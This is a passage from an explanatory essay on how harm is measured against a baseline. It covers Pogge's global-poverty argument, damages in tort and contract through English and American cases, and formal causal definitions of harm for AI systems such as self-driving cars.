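
Risse recognizes the danger that one could defend the segregation laws of the American South in the same way. He replies that those laws gave some members of a single society an inferior status, and that we can identify who was responsible. Pogge answers that Risse himself describes the world as one continuous society, and that the politically influential elites of rich countries are easy enough to identify. The difference in status is real, but Pogge doubts it matters much. He imagines a form of slavery that anyone could fall into by failing to repay a debt, and it seems no easier to justify.

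The comparison with slavery shows that an improvement over the past doesn't prove the present order harmless, but it doesn't show that we should use Pogge's baseline instead. Slaveholders bought, sold and whipped people, so even someone who thinks that nobody owes strangers any help can agree that slaveholders did harm. The global order may also actively harm the poor, or it may mostly leave them as they are, and Pogge's critics think he has not shown which.

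### Fair rules or no avoidable poverty

Pogge's own standard is that any order people impose on others must fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. Nearly everyone thinks justice requires at least this much, so he hopes to avoid arguing about what else it requires.

According to Patten's *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, "a just order" could still mean either an order with fair rules, whatever results they produce, or one in which nobody falls below a minimum standard of living if this is avoidable. Both would give us entitlement baselines, but only the second entitles people to enough to live on.

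Fair rules are the easier baseline to defend. If rich countries use their bargaining power to get lopsided trade rules, and these leave people abroad much poorer than fair rules would, even libertarians will find it hard to deny the harm. Patten imagines that 18 million people a year die from poverty under the present rules and that 2 million would die under fair ones. The present rules would then cause 16 million deaths a year. Patten finds that figure incredible, because fair international rules don't guarantee that poor countries will be governed well. Even rich democracies, under rules they have shaped for their own benefit, often fail to help their poorest citizens.

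If many people would still be poor under fair rules, the rich countries don't harm those people by this standard. Pogge must then either say that the rich owe them nothing but private charity, or admit that the rich have a duty to help.

The second baseline avoids this difficulty, since by definition it contains no avoidable poverty. To show what is wrong with it, Patten describes two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade freely under the same rules. Everyone in Rich is comfortable, but some people in Poor fall below the minimum. If Poor could put tariffs on Rich's goods while Rich let Poor's goods in freely, everyone in both countries would be above the minimum. By this baseline, Rich therefore harms Poor by insisting on free trade in both directions.

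Now suppose that the wealthy citizens of Poor could achieve the same result through reforms at home, but refuse. It seems unfair to say that Rich is doing the harm when those citizens could end the poverty themselves. Yet if we say that Rich isn't doing any harm, we again have to ask whether Rich has a duty to help.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that 12 million people a year would die from poverty under fair rules and 1 million under the rules that were best at preventing it. With 18 million actual deaths, the present order causes 6 million on the first baseline and 17 million on the second. The additional 11 million are people whom the rich countries could save by going beyond fairness. On Patten's view, calling their deaths harms merely renames the duty to help. He accepts that the rich should help, so he does not dispute premise 2. He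 objects to premise 1 because it stretches the idea of harm to include failures to aid.

According to *An Objection to Pogge*, a set of lecture slides, Pogge replies that he does not accept a merely formal standard of justice and that his human-rights standard is "a negative constraint on which institutional schemes it is permissible to impose". The standard therefore limits what the rich may impose rather than specifying whom they must help.

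This reply has some force, because the duty it describes falls only on people who take part in imposing the rules. If the rich lived on an island and had no dealings with the poor, they would not have this duty, though they might still have a duty to help. In practice, however, the rich and the poor nearly always have some dealings, and some change in the rules could relieve most kinds of need. The fact that the standard is minimal doesn't answer Patten's complaint either, because the complaint is about the kind of duty the rich have until the poor reach that standard, not about how low the standard is.

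Daskal explains the difficulty with a list of four duties:

- Don't kill.
- Rescue people.
- Don't take part in institutions that kill.
- Don't take part in institutions that fail to rescue people.

The last duty gets its force from the duty to rescue, and wording it as a prohibition doesn't make it any stricter. If rescuing people isn't very important, taking part in an institution that fails to rescue them can't be very bad either. Similarly, in the collapse argument, someone who accepts premise 1 can call the withheld sandwich a harm, but can't then assume in premise 4 that every harm is as hard to justify as a beating.

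Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects that even if rich states harm the poor, it doesn't follow that the citizens of those states do. If a local strongwoman spends part of the taxes she collects on killing people, the taxpayers are not murderers, even if they foresaw the killings.

### Leaving aid out of the baseline

The remaining way to keep the distinction between harming and failing to help is to revise premise 1 so that the baseline includes only entitlements other than aid. You would then harm people if you left them worse off than they would have been had you respected their rights against violence, theft, fraud and the like. Someone who lets a stranger drown would do no harm, and the collapse argument would stop before step 3.

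Pogge's 2007 chapter comes close to this. He grants that nobody has an open-ended duty to supply necessities to everyone who needs them, but he describes a right not to be foreseeably and avoidably deprived of one's livelihood. A ruler violates this right by taking half of what farmers grow for export and leaving many of them to starve. So do people upstream who needlessly poison the fish that others live on. Both are clear harms, and a libertarian could agree.

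These cases are clear because the farmers and the fishing families had a livelihood to lose, whereas someone born without land or work has never had one. To say that the global order deprives this person of a livelihood, we have to compare their life with the one they would have had under better rules, which raises Patten's question again.

Daskal thinks we can often answer it by comparing a set of global rules with having no global rules on that subject. His example is TRIPS, an international agreement that requires developing countries to enforce patents on medicines. Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis object that patents make existing medicines too expensive for the poor, and that companies have little reason to develop medicines for diseases that mainly affect the poor. Before TRIPS, countries were essentially free to set their own patent rules. Compared with that, the higher prices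 are a harm, but the lack of research is not, because companies had even less reason to do it before. So there may be a duty to pay for the missing research, as Hollis and Pogge propose, but it is a duty to help.

This seems a sensible way to separate the two complaints. Daskal's next question, whether TRIPS is better or worse *overall* for the global poor than the earlier rules, is less satisfactory. A patient who dies because a cheap copy of a medicine is illegal gains nothing from a new medicine that saves someone else ten years later.

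Removing one set of rules at a time also brings back the preemption problem. Suppose a rich country keeps out foreign sugar with both a tariff and a ban, either of which would be enough. Foreign farmers would still sell no sugar there if only one were removed, so on this test neither measure harms them. An entitlement baseline does better. If the farmers are entitled to sell to willing buyers, we compare their situation with one in which the rich country has neither measure.

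But if the entitlement baseline excluded every duty to provide something, Bob would no longer count as harming his dog by not feeding it, and the father would no longer count as harming his daughter. We should therefore exclude only duties to help others simply because they need it. Bob and the father have each taken on a duty to a particular dependant, and the employer promised the bonus, so the baseline still includes their duties.

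Cases involving property are harder to classify. Suppose a starving man tries to take grain from a full barn, and a guard turns him away. If the owner has an absolute right to the grain, the guard is only refusing help. But John Locke thought that people who take things from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. If ownership depends on a condition like that, the guard may be keeping the man from food he has a right to take, and so harming him.

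As Pierik (2013) recounts in *Do We Have a Negative Duty Towards the Global Poor?*, Pogge similarly argues that the rich have taken most of the benefit of the world's natural resources without compensating those they exclude. So even if the baseline leaves out aid, much of the world's poverty could count as a harm. Two people who both leave out aid can still disagree about the guard because they disagree about who owns what.

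Someone who accepts premise 2 may still ask why the baseline should ignore help that people are owed. The answer needs an independent reason, such as Foot's and Quinn's view that interfering with people takes more justification than withholding aid from them. Saying that withholding help isn't harming would assume the point in dispute.

If that view is right, we can keep the distinction between harming and failing to help by leaving aid out of the baseline. But the justification for the distinction would come from the argument about interference, not from the choice of baseline. If the view is wrong, we could still define harm in the same way, but it would make no important difference whether a rich country was harming the poor or failing to help them.

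Either way, the duty to help needs its own defence. Gilabert (2005), in *The duty to eradicate global poverty*, argues that causing someone's poverty is enough to create a duty of justice to assist them, but isn't necessary for one. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom Daskal quotes, says that when someone is suffering severely and others could end it with little sacrifice, worrying about who caused it is a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace".

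Suppose a rich country opened its markets and stopped buying oil from dictators, and a drought then left a family abroad starving. If harm is measured against a baseline without aid, the country probably wouldn't harm the family by sending nothing. It could still owe them food, because they would die without it and the country could easily afford to send it.

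## Loss in tort and contract

A judge who awards damages has to choose a baseline to calculate the sum, while a philosopher can leave the choice open. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States use two standard measures. In tort, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and assault, they try to put the claimant where he or she would have been without the wrong. In contract, they try to put the claimant where he or she would have been if the defendant had kept the promise.

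The contract measure applies an entitlement baseline to promises. If the employer's promise of a bonus is legally binding, the worker who is at 104 instead of 107 can claim 3. The tort measure resembles a counterfactual baseline but also depends on what the defendant owed.

### The promised hand

American law students often learn the two measures from the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929). George Hawkins burned his right palm on an electric wire. About nine years later a surgeon, McGee, removed the scar tissue and grafted on skin from Hawkins's chest, after allegedly guaranteeing "a hundred percent good hand". According to Open Casebook, the palm then grew thick, matted hair and sometimes bled.

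The trial judge told the jury to compensate Hawkins for his pain and for any injury beyond the one he already had. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that damages should instead be the value of the hand McGee had promised minus the value of the hand Hawkins now had, plus any incidental losses that both sides could have had in mind when they made the contract.

Suppose the hand was worth 60 before the operation and is worth 40 now. A perfect hand would be worth 100, and a careful surgeon would have improved this one to 75.

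| Comparison situation | Hand there | Hand now | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A careful operation | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| The promised result | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Contract damages are 60, while tort damages are 20 if the wrong was operating at all. Under the contract measure, Hawkins could recover even if the operation had made his hand no worse, because a hand that stayed at 60 would still be 40 short of what was promised.

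The baseline also determines whether the pain of surgery counts as a loss. It does if the baseline is no operation, because Hawkins would then have had no such pain. If the baseline is McGee keeping his promise, Hawkins would have suffered the ordinary pain of an operation anyway. The court therefore treated that pain as part of what Hawkins was willing to contribute in return for a good hand.

### Without the wrong and without the act

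The middle row of the table shows why "without the wrong" differs from "without the act". If it was reasonable to operate and McGee's only fault was carelessness, then without the wrong Hawkins would have had a careful operation. Tort damages are then 35, although Hawkins would have been at only 60 if McGee had not operated. Feinberg wanted the same answer for the negligent doctor who helps a patient less than a competent one would have.

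The difference can also reduce damages. Suppose a driver doing 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a pedestrian and breaks her hip. At 30, the car would still have hit her but only bruised her. The pedestrian would be unhurt if the driver had stayed at home, but the wrong was speeding, not driving, so the court compares the broken hip with the bruises.

When the wrong is an omission, the baseline is what would have happened if the defendant had done the missing act. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman drank tea that contained arsenic and died after a hospital doctor sent him home without examining him. The doctor had breached a duty, but the watchman's widow lost her claim because prompt treatment would probably not have saved him. If it would have, she could have recovered damages even though the hospital had only failed to help.

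The rule also avoids the preemption problem in cases like Bobby Knight's. English judges don't let defendants escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have committed a different wrong, so Knight could not rely on his readiness to tear off Phil's arms. The baseline replaces his conduct with lawful conduct, much as a duty-based baseline does. It normally leaves everyone else's conduct unchanged, which causes problems when other people have behaved badly too.

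### Expectation, reliance and restitution

The contract measure needs more defence than the tort measure, though it seems natural to lawyers. *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue 1936) distinguishes three interests that a court might protect. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100,000 for land worth $130,000, puts down a $10,000 deposit and spends $2,000 checking that the seller owns it. The seller then backs out and keeps the deposit.

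| Interest | What the court tries to do | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Make the seller give back what the buyer handed over | $10,000 |
| Reliance | Put the buyer back in the position they were in before the promise | $12,000 |
| Expectation | Put the buyer in the position they would be in had the seller kept the promise | $40,000 |

The expectation award is $40,000 because the buyer is now $12,000 down but would have been $28,000 up after paying for the checks.

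Fuller and Perdue think the case for a remedy gets weaker from one row to the next. If A takes one unit from B, the gap between them grows by two, because A gains the unit that B loses. Someone who spent money because of a promise has lost something, even if nobody gained it. But someone who only expected to profit asks the court for "something he never had". Judges call this compensation, but Fuller and Perdue argue that the lost profit counts as a loss only "by reference to an unstated ought".

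They then look for a reason to protect expectations anyway. One possible reason is that people feel robbed when someone breaks a promise to them, but courts enforce only some promises, and they don't choose them by how angry the victims are. Another theory treats a contract as a private law the parties make for themselves. That law usually leaves out what should happen if someone breaks it, so a court could respect it and still award only the $12,000.

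A more promising reason is that in an economy that runs on credit, people treat promises of future payment as property they already have, so a broken promise reduces the victim's present wealth. Fuller and Perdue recognize that this reasoning is circular, since a promise has a market value partly because courts enforce it. Entitlement baselines for harm have the same kind of circularity.

Their own explanation is mainly practical. Reliance is hard to prove, especially when it means passing up other opportunities. A busy doctor may charge the full fee for a missed appointment because another patient could have had the slot. Similarly, if our buyer turned down equally good land elsewhere, they would have gained $28,000 without the seller's promise, and a full reliance award would also be $40,000. Fuller and Perdue add that businesspeople would hesitate to act on agreements if they had to prove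 every such loss in court.

This explains the expectation measure well for ordinary bargains, but much less well for gifts. Fuller and Perdue report a debate about an uncle who promises Johnny $1,000 to buy a car. Johnny buys one for $500, and the uncle refuses to pay. The contracts scholar Samuel Williston thought the uncle should owe the full $1,000 if Johnny had acted as expected. A questioner named Coudert couldn't see why Johnny should get the car and $500 more.

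*The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, a reply to Fuller and Perdue, holds their article largely responsible for the gap between contract theory and the way lawyers analyse contracts. One answer to them is that the buyer gains a right to the land as soon as both sides agree, so a seller who backs out takes away something the buyer already has. "Compensation" is then the right word, but the buyer's loss still depends on having that right. Without it, the buyer is out of pocket by $12,000 and has otherwise only missed a good deal. Similarly, a worker who never relied on the promised bonus can be owed 3 without having suffered a harm of 3.

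### The purpose of the duty

In tort, comparing the claimant's position with what it would have been without the wrong can make a defendant pay for too much. In the UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), Lord Sumption begins with Lord Hoffmann's example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly says that it is fit, and the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled. He is then injured in a way unrelated to his knee. He would not have been injured without the doctor's mistake, yet it seems wrong to make the doctor pay.

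Lord Hoffmann used the example in *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), a House of Lords case known as SAAMCO. Lenders had relied on careless property valuations, and then the market fell. Suppose a valuer values a building at £10 million when it is worth £7 million. A bank lends £9 million on it, although it would have lent nothing had it known the true value. The borrower defaults, and the building sells for £4 million. Ignoring interest, the bank has lost £5 million.

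The Court of Appeal would have awarded the whole loss, because without the careless valuation there would have been no loan. Lord Hoffmann called this "the wrong place to begin". A court should first decide what kind of loss the valuer had a duty to prevent. The valuer supplied one figure and did not advise the bank whether to lend, so he is liable only for the consequences of that figure being wrong. He therefore owes £3 million, the amount of the overvaluation, and the bank bears the other £2 million.

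Lord Hoffmann also thought it would be paradoxical if a valuer who was merely careless owed more than one who had guaranteed the figure. The limit is therefore based on the contract measure. The bank must be worse off than if it hadn't lent, and it can recover that loss only to the extent that it is also worse off than if the valuation had been true.

In the 2017 case, the claimant recovered nothing because of this limit. A businessman, Richard Gabriel, lent £200,000 to a friend who was supposed to develop a disused heating tower. Gabriel's solicitor carelessly drew up documents stating that the loan would pay for the building work, when most of it would pay off a debt. Gabriel would not have lent the money if he had known this. But the work would have cost far more than £200,000, so he would have lost his money even if the loan had been used as the documents stated.

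The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The accountants Grant Thornton had wrongly advised the society that it could use "hedge accounting", which set its interest-rate contracts against its mortgages and made its finances look steadier. When Grant Thornton realised the mistake in 2013, the society no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and it ended the contracts early at a cost of over £32 million, according to the court's press summary. The court held Grant Thornton liable but halved the damages, because the society had contributed to the loss by matching its mortgages and contracts badly.

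Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, who gave the leading judgment, ask what risk the duty was meant to guard against and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had sought the advice to find out whether it could afford these contracts under the regulator's rules, and it lost money because it could not. They use the question of what would have happened if the advice had been right only as a cross-check, because they fear that trials will otherwise become contests between "elaborately constructed worlds".

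The fear is reasonable even in the simple case of the bank. To work out how the bank would have done if the building had really been worth £10 million, we have to decide how far its price would then have fallen. If it had fallen by £3 million, as the actual price did, the bank would have lost £2 million anyway and can claim £3 million. If it had fallen by the same proportion as the actual price, the building would have sold for about £5.7 million, and the bank can claim only about £1.7 million.

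On the same day, the court decided *Meadows v Khan*. A woman who wanted to avoid having a child with haemophilia asked whether she carried the gene, and her doctor carelessly reassured her. Her son had both haemophilia and autism, which are unrelated. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, so the costs of both conditions would have been avoided without the doctor's mistake. The court awarded £1.4 million for the haemophilia, not the £9 million for both conditions, because the consultation had been about haemophilia alone.

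Dias, Parker and Wijewardane (2024), in *Scope of Duty in 2024*, ask whether these decisions have changed anything. The purpose test gives clear answers about the knee and the haemophilia, where the claimant asked about one risk and suffered another. Its answers are less certain when a business takes advice as part of a larger plan. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both considered the scope of Grant Thornton's duty and decided that the accountants owed nothing for the loss from ending the contracts. In the Supreme Court, Lord Leggatt agreed with the majority that they were liable, but he based his decision on causation.

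The rule limits who must pay for a loss, but there was still a loss. The mountaineer is worse off than if the doctor had been careful, however the court defines the doctor's duty.

### Lost chances

All of these calculations assume that we know what would have happened without the wrong, but often we know only the odds. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a House of Lords case, a doctor carelessly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years free of disease was 42% when he first saw the doctor and 25% by the time of the trial.

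English judges usually treat a past event as certain if it was more likely than not, and otherwise as not having happened. They apply the same rule to most questions about what *would* have happened in the past. Since Gregg would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment, he had not shown that the delay cost him those years. He argued that he had at least lost a chance, and that the chance itself was worth something. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

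The two approaches give very different awards. Baroness Hale used the example of a leg worth £100,000. Suppose a doctor's mistake removes all chance of saving it.

| Chance of saving the leg with proper care | Award if the court asks what probably would have happened | Award for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £100,000 | £90,000 |
| 55% | £100,000 | £55,000 |
| 45% | nothing | £45,000 |
| 20% | nothing | £20,000 |

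Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it would be "irrational and indefensible" to give a remedy for losing a 55% chance and none for losing a 45% chance. If a hundred patients each lose a 45% chance of keeping a leg, proper care would have saved about 45 of those legs, but under the usual rule none of the patients gets a remedy.

Lord Hoffmann answered that Gregg's disease had a definite cause, whether or not anyone could discover it. In an earlier case, *Hotson*, a boy fell out of a tree and injured his hip, and a hospital missed the injury for five days. The trial judge awarded damages for a lost 25% chance of saving the joint. The House of Lords reversed this because the fall had already settled whether enough blood vessels survived, and probably too few had. On this view the boy had no chance left to lose, and the 25% described what people knew about his hip.

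According to the statistics for Gregg's disease, out of a hundred patients like him, 42 would survive with prompt treatment and 25 with late treatment. If we assume that late treatment never saves anyone whom prompt treatment would not, the delay makes a difference to 17 of them. Another 58 would die within ten years or relapse either way, and 25 would do well either way. So when a patient fares badly after late treatment, the chance that the delay caused this is 17 in 75, or about 23%. An award for a lost chance would give something to all 75, which would be too much for the 58 and too little for the 17.

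That is a good objection if damages have to match each person's actual loss, but the usual rule matches actual losses no better, since it gives nothing to the 17. Courts do award damages for lost chances in other cases. A woman who missed the final stage of a beauty contest recovered damages for her lost chance of winning, and clients recover from solicitors who miss the deadline for a lawsuit. Lord Hoffmann suggested that these cases might differ partly because the outcomes depended on other people's free choices, and that a chance of money can resemble property, like a lottery ticket. It is still odd that a client can recover for losing a 40% chance of winning money when a patient can't recover for losing a 40% chance of living.

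Baroness Hale found the practical difficulties decisive. If claimants could choose between the two columns of the table, they would claim the larger amount, and doctors would nearly always pay something. If everyone had to use the right-hand column, the many people with strong cases would get less than they do now. She added that Gregg might have succeeded with a smaller claim, for extra pain or a somewhat shorter life expectancy, but his lawyers had concentrated on his lost chance of a cure.

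### Later events that would have caused the loss anyway

Sometimes we know that the victim would have suffered something just as bad anyway. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a House of Lords case, a careless driver injured a pedestrian's leg and left it stiff. Before the claim came to trial, robbers shot the man in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting, because the pedestrian would have lost the leg by then even without the accident.

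Let a sound leg be worth 100, a stiff leg 70 and an amputated leg 40. After the shooting, the man is at 40. Without the driver's wrong but with the robbers', he would still be at 40, so the driver's wrong makes him no worse off after the shooting. Without the robbers' wrong but with the driver's, he would be at 70, so the robbers owe 30. He could then claim only half of the 60 he has lost, though the two wrongs caused all of it. The Lords avoided this shortfall by holding that the driver had to go on paying for the stiff leg, which leaves 30 for each wrong. They kept the trial judge's finding that the man was a quarter to blame for the accident, so the driver paid 75% of his share.

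According to *Baker v Willoughby [1970] AC 467*, a summary of the case, the man tried several jobs after the accident, had to give some up because of his injury, and was sorting scrap metal when the robbers arrived. This complicates the calculation because, without the accident, he might never have been there. Under a strict counterfactual baseline, the driver might then be responsible for the amputation too. The argument in court was instead based on the premise that the shooting would have happened anyway.

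In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), the later event was an illness. A butcher slipped at work because of his employer's fault and injured his back, which halved his earning capacity. Three years later, before the trial, doctors found an unrelated disease of the spine that left him unable to work at all. The House of Lords held that the employer's liability for lost earnings ended when the disease would have stopped him working anyway. Several judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, but the House did not overrule it.

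A rights-based baseline fits both results. If everyone had respected both men's rights, nobody would have shot the pedestrian and he would still have a sound leg, but the butcher would still have developed the disease. However, this baseline makes the driver's liability depend on luck. If the pedestrian had lost his leg to an infection instead of the shooting, the driver could have stopped paying, even though the careless driving and the disability would have been the same. The best defence is that somebody has to bear the missing 30, and it is better for the careless driver to bear it than the victim.

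### Earnings tables

Courts also have to predict what an injured person would have earned. When the victim is a child with no work record, American economists usually start from tables of average earnings, and many of these tables separate people by sex or race. In a 2009 survey of forensic economists, who prepare such estimates for trials, 92% said they considered a child's sex and 44% the child's race.

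Suppose lead paint leaves a five-year-old girl unable ever to work. In the earnings tables, the lifetime figure is $2.4 million for men, $1.6 million for women and $2 million for both sexes combined. If the court uses the women's table, her landlord owes $800,000 less than he would for the same injury to her brother.

The landlord's lawyer can defend this as ordinary tort law. Without the wrong, the girl would have grown up in the world as it is, where women earn less, and the landlord should not have to make up for a gap he did not create. The argument is serious because the tort baseline normally holds other people's conduct fixed.

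It has several weaknesses. A girl of five may still be working sixty years from now, but the table describes women who started work decades ago. Courts also don't use every statistic that might improve a prediction, and few judges would welcome a table of earnings by religion, even an accurate one. Part of the gap in pay comes from discrimination, which is itself a wrong, and in *Baker* the Lords refused to let a second person's wrong reduce what the first wrongdoer owed. The legal scholars Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko add that such tables make it cheaper to injure some people than others. A landlord with two contaminated buildings would save money by first cleaning up the one whose tenants have higher expected earnings.

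Some courts and legislatures have restricted the practice. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), a case about a boy with lead poisoning, the federal judge Jack Weinstein barred the defence from using the boy's Hispanic ethnicity to argue that he would probably not have earned an advanced degree. Weinstein held that this would violate the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. Since 2020, California law has prohibited reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. Israel's Supreme Court went further in *Abu Hanna* (2005), a case about an infant girl from an Arab village. It held that courts should normally presume that a young child would have earned the national average wage.

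A ban on reductions does not settle which table to use instead. Under the combined table, the girl would get $400,000 more than before, but her brother would get $400,000 less than under the men's table. Using the men's table for both would avoid any reduction, but defendants would pay $400,000 more per child than the overall average.

Removing race and sex from the baseline still leaves other inequality in it. In Weinstein's case, the boy's parents had university degrees, which was evidence that he would have done well. The same kind of evidence would reduce the award to a child whose parents had left school at 16. Israel's presumption avoids this for young children by largely giving up on predicting what the particular child would have earned.

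### Perry on harm and compensation

Stephen Perry holds that harm requires a worsening over time, and he argues that tort law presupposes this idea of harm too. He thinks we should separate the harm that entitles someone to sue from the calculation of what they should receive. A negligence claim needs some damage, and the basic case is a change for the worse, as when a sound leg becomes stiff. The court later compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, to work out what the wrong caused and how much money would repair it.

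This explains why McGee's operation harms Hawkins if it reduces the hand from 60 to 40, and why the further 40 he can claim in contract comes from the promise. It also explains *Baker*. The driver harmed the pedestrian on the day of the accident, and nothing the robbers did later could change that, although their actions could affect how much the driver should pay.

Perry's view works less well for people whose job is to make others better off. Suppose McGee had made no promise about the result, and his carelessness left the hand at 60 when a careful operation would have brought it to 75. The hand is no worse than before, but a tort court could still award 15. Perry might say that McGee set back the hand's potential to improve, which is what Perry tentatively says about people who prevent others from recovering. But a scarred hand that has been the same for nine years has no natural tendency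 to improve. It could have reached 75 only with a surgeon's help, and the court counts the missing 15 as a loss because McGee had taken on a duty to operate with care.

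## Formal definitions of harm with a default built in

Someone who programs a machine to avoid harm has to choose a baseline in advance, whereas a court can choose one after an injury, once it knows the facts. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) argue that self-driving cars and similar systems need a formal definition because, unlike people, they have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. Language models now pick up the everyday use of the word, but that leaves many of the hard cases open. Lawmakers need a definition too. The 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

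Most recent formal definitions use structural causal models. The case of the gardener and the Queen used a small one, with variables linked by an equation. Larger models have an equation for each variable that depends on others, and circumstances outside the model fix the rest. To find what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we replace the equation for that act with a fixed value and work through the other equations again.

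### Three conditions

Beckers and colleagues add two things to a causal model to get what they call a causal utility model. One is a number between 0 and 1 for how good each outcome is for the person. The other is a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An act then harms someone if there is an alternative act for which the first two of these conditions hold, and *strictly* harms them if all three do:

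1. The actual outcome is worse than the default utility.
2. The act, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
3. The outcome that would really have followed from the alternative is no worse than the actual one.

The second or third condition can hold without the other because the test for causation allows us to hold some facts fixed. Batman's heart attack killed him just before a cannonball would have. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Being alive is the obvious default, so the heart attack harmed him. It harmed him strictly, because he would have been equally badly off without it, killed by the cannonball.

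The second condition also helps with Slow Decline, in which a doctor can slow a disease but not stop it. Even if the default is the patient's earlier level of well-being, the doctor does no harm, because no alternative would have led to a better outcome.

However, the definition considers every alternative in the model, not just the one the agent would otherwise have chosen. Knight therefore harms Phil, because he could have left him alone. Without the default in its first condition, the definition would resemble Carlson's Maximizing Account, on which you harm a stranger by keeping your savings. Batman could have given Robin the golf clubs, so he avoids harming Robin only if the default is that Robin has no clubs.

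### A tip and a fence

Beckers and colleagues use the example of a customer who considers tipping a waiter and decides not to, which shows how much depends on the default. The well-being figures in the table are invented.

| | United States | A European country without tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Waiter's well-being with a tip | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Waiter's actual well-being | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Default utility | 0.6 | 0.5 |
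| Is the outcome below the default? | Yes | No |
| Did the customer cause it, rather than a better one? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Harm | No harm |

The two cases have the same equations and the same utilities. Beckers and colleagues justify the American default by saying that waiters there depend on tips and almost always get them, which sounds like a normal-course baseline. In Golf Clubs, they say, nothing suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" the clubs, but the default would change if Robin were Batman's caddie and had received a new set every season. "Entitled to expect" combines what someone is owed with what usually happens. Those two baselines agree for the caddie but differ for Nozick's slave, who is usually beaten every day but is owed freedom from beatings.

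Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver may need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures the driver. Being unhurt has a utility of 1 for the driver, being injured by the fence 0.5, and hitting the stationary car 0.

The manufacturer says the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. If we remove the turn into the fence but hold fixed that the two cars did not collide, the driver is unhurt. So the turn caused the injury and, if the default is being unhurt, harmed the driver. But if the car had really done nothing, the two cars would have collided, so the third condition fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and call it justified. The driver replies that the car could also have sounded an alert, and he would then have swerved around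 the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, the third condition holds and the car strictly harmed him.

This also gives the right result in Near Accident. The bystander's shove harms the pedestrian but does not strictly harm her, which fits the common view that she skinned her knee but was not harmed overall. The driver and the manufacturer agree about the default but disagree about which options the car had, and engineers could test the driver's claim.

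It isn't always clear which options belong in the model. In the conference version of the paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica saves Betty from drowning by pulling her out of a river by the arm, which breaks. If the only alternative is to let Betty drown, Veronica does no harm. If Veronica could also have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, she harms Betty when the default is a safe rescue, but not when the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues think reasonable people could defend either model.

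Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong result. Beckers and colleagues say that a surgeon who can offer only temporary relief does not harm the patient, because nothing better was possible. But they also discuss someone who must choose which of two children will live. If we hold the chosen child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the other child, both survive. The definition therefore implies that the choice strictly harms the person who makes it, although no available choice would have saved both children. It seems better to say that whoever forced the choice did the harm.

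### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm relative to a default action. The harm an act does is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, or zero if they would not have been better off. When the outcome is uncertain, they average this amount over the possible outcomes. This is the counterfactual comparison, except that any alternative action can be chosen as the default.

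They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. The default action is no treatment.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

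A system that considers only survival rates would be indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer the first, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To build this preference into a machine, they subtract a penalty for harm:

*score = expected well-being − harm aversion × expected harm*

An ordinary aversion to risk does not have the same effect. In another of their examples, a client has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a lot of variation. An AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that dislikes variation never chooses the trade, however strong its dislike, because scaling or cancelling the investment is always better by its own measure. An assistant that dislikes *causing* losses will make the trade if its harm aversion is high enough, since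 the market would have varied anyway.

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about "factual" objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Standard machine learning uses such objectives. The theorem covers cases with a default action and at least two others, where no action's worst outcome is as good as another's best. In these cases, for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a system can maximise that objective by acting in a needlessly harmful way, even if it is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have been at least as good for the person on average, with less expected harm.

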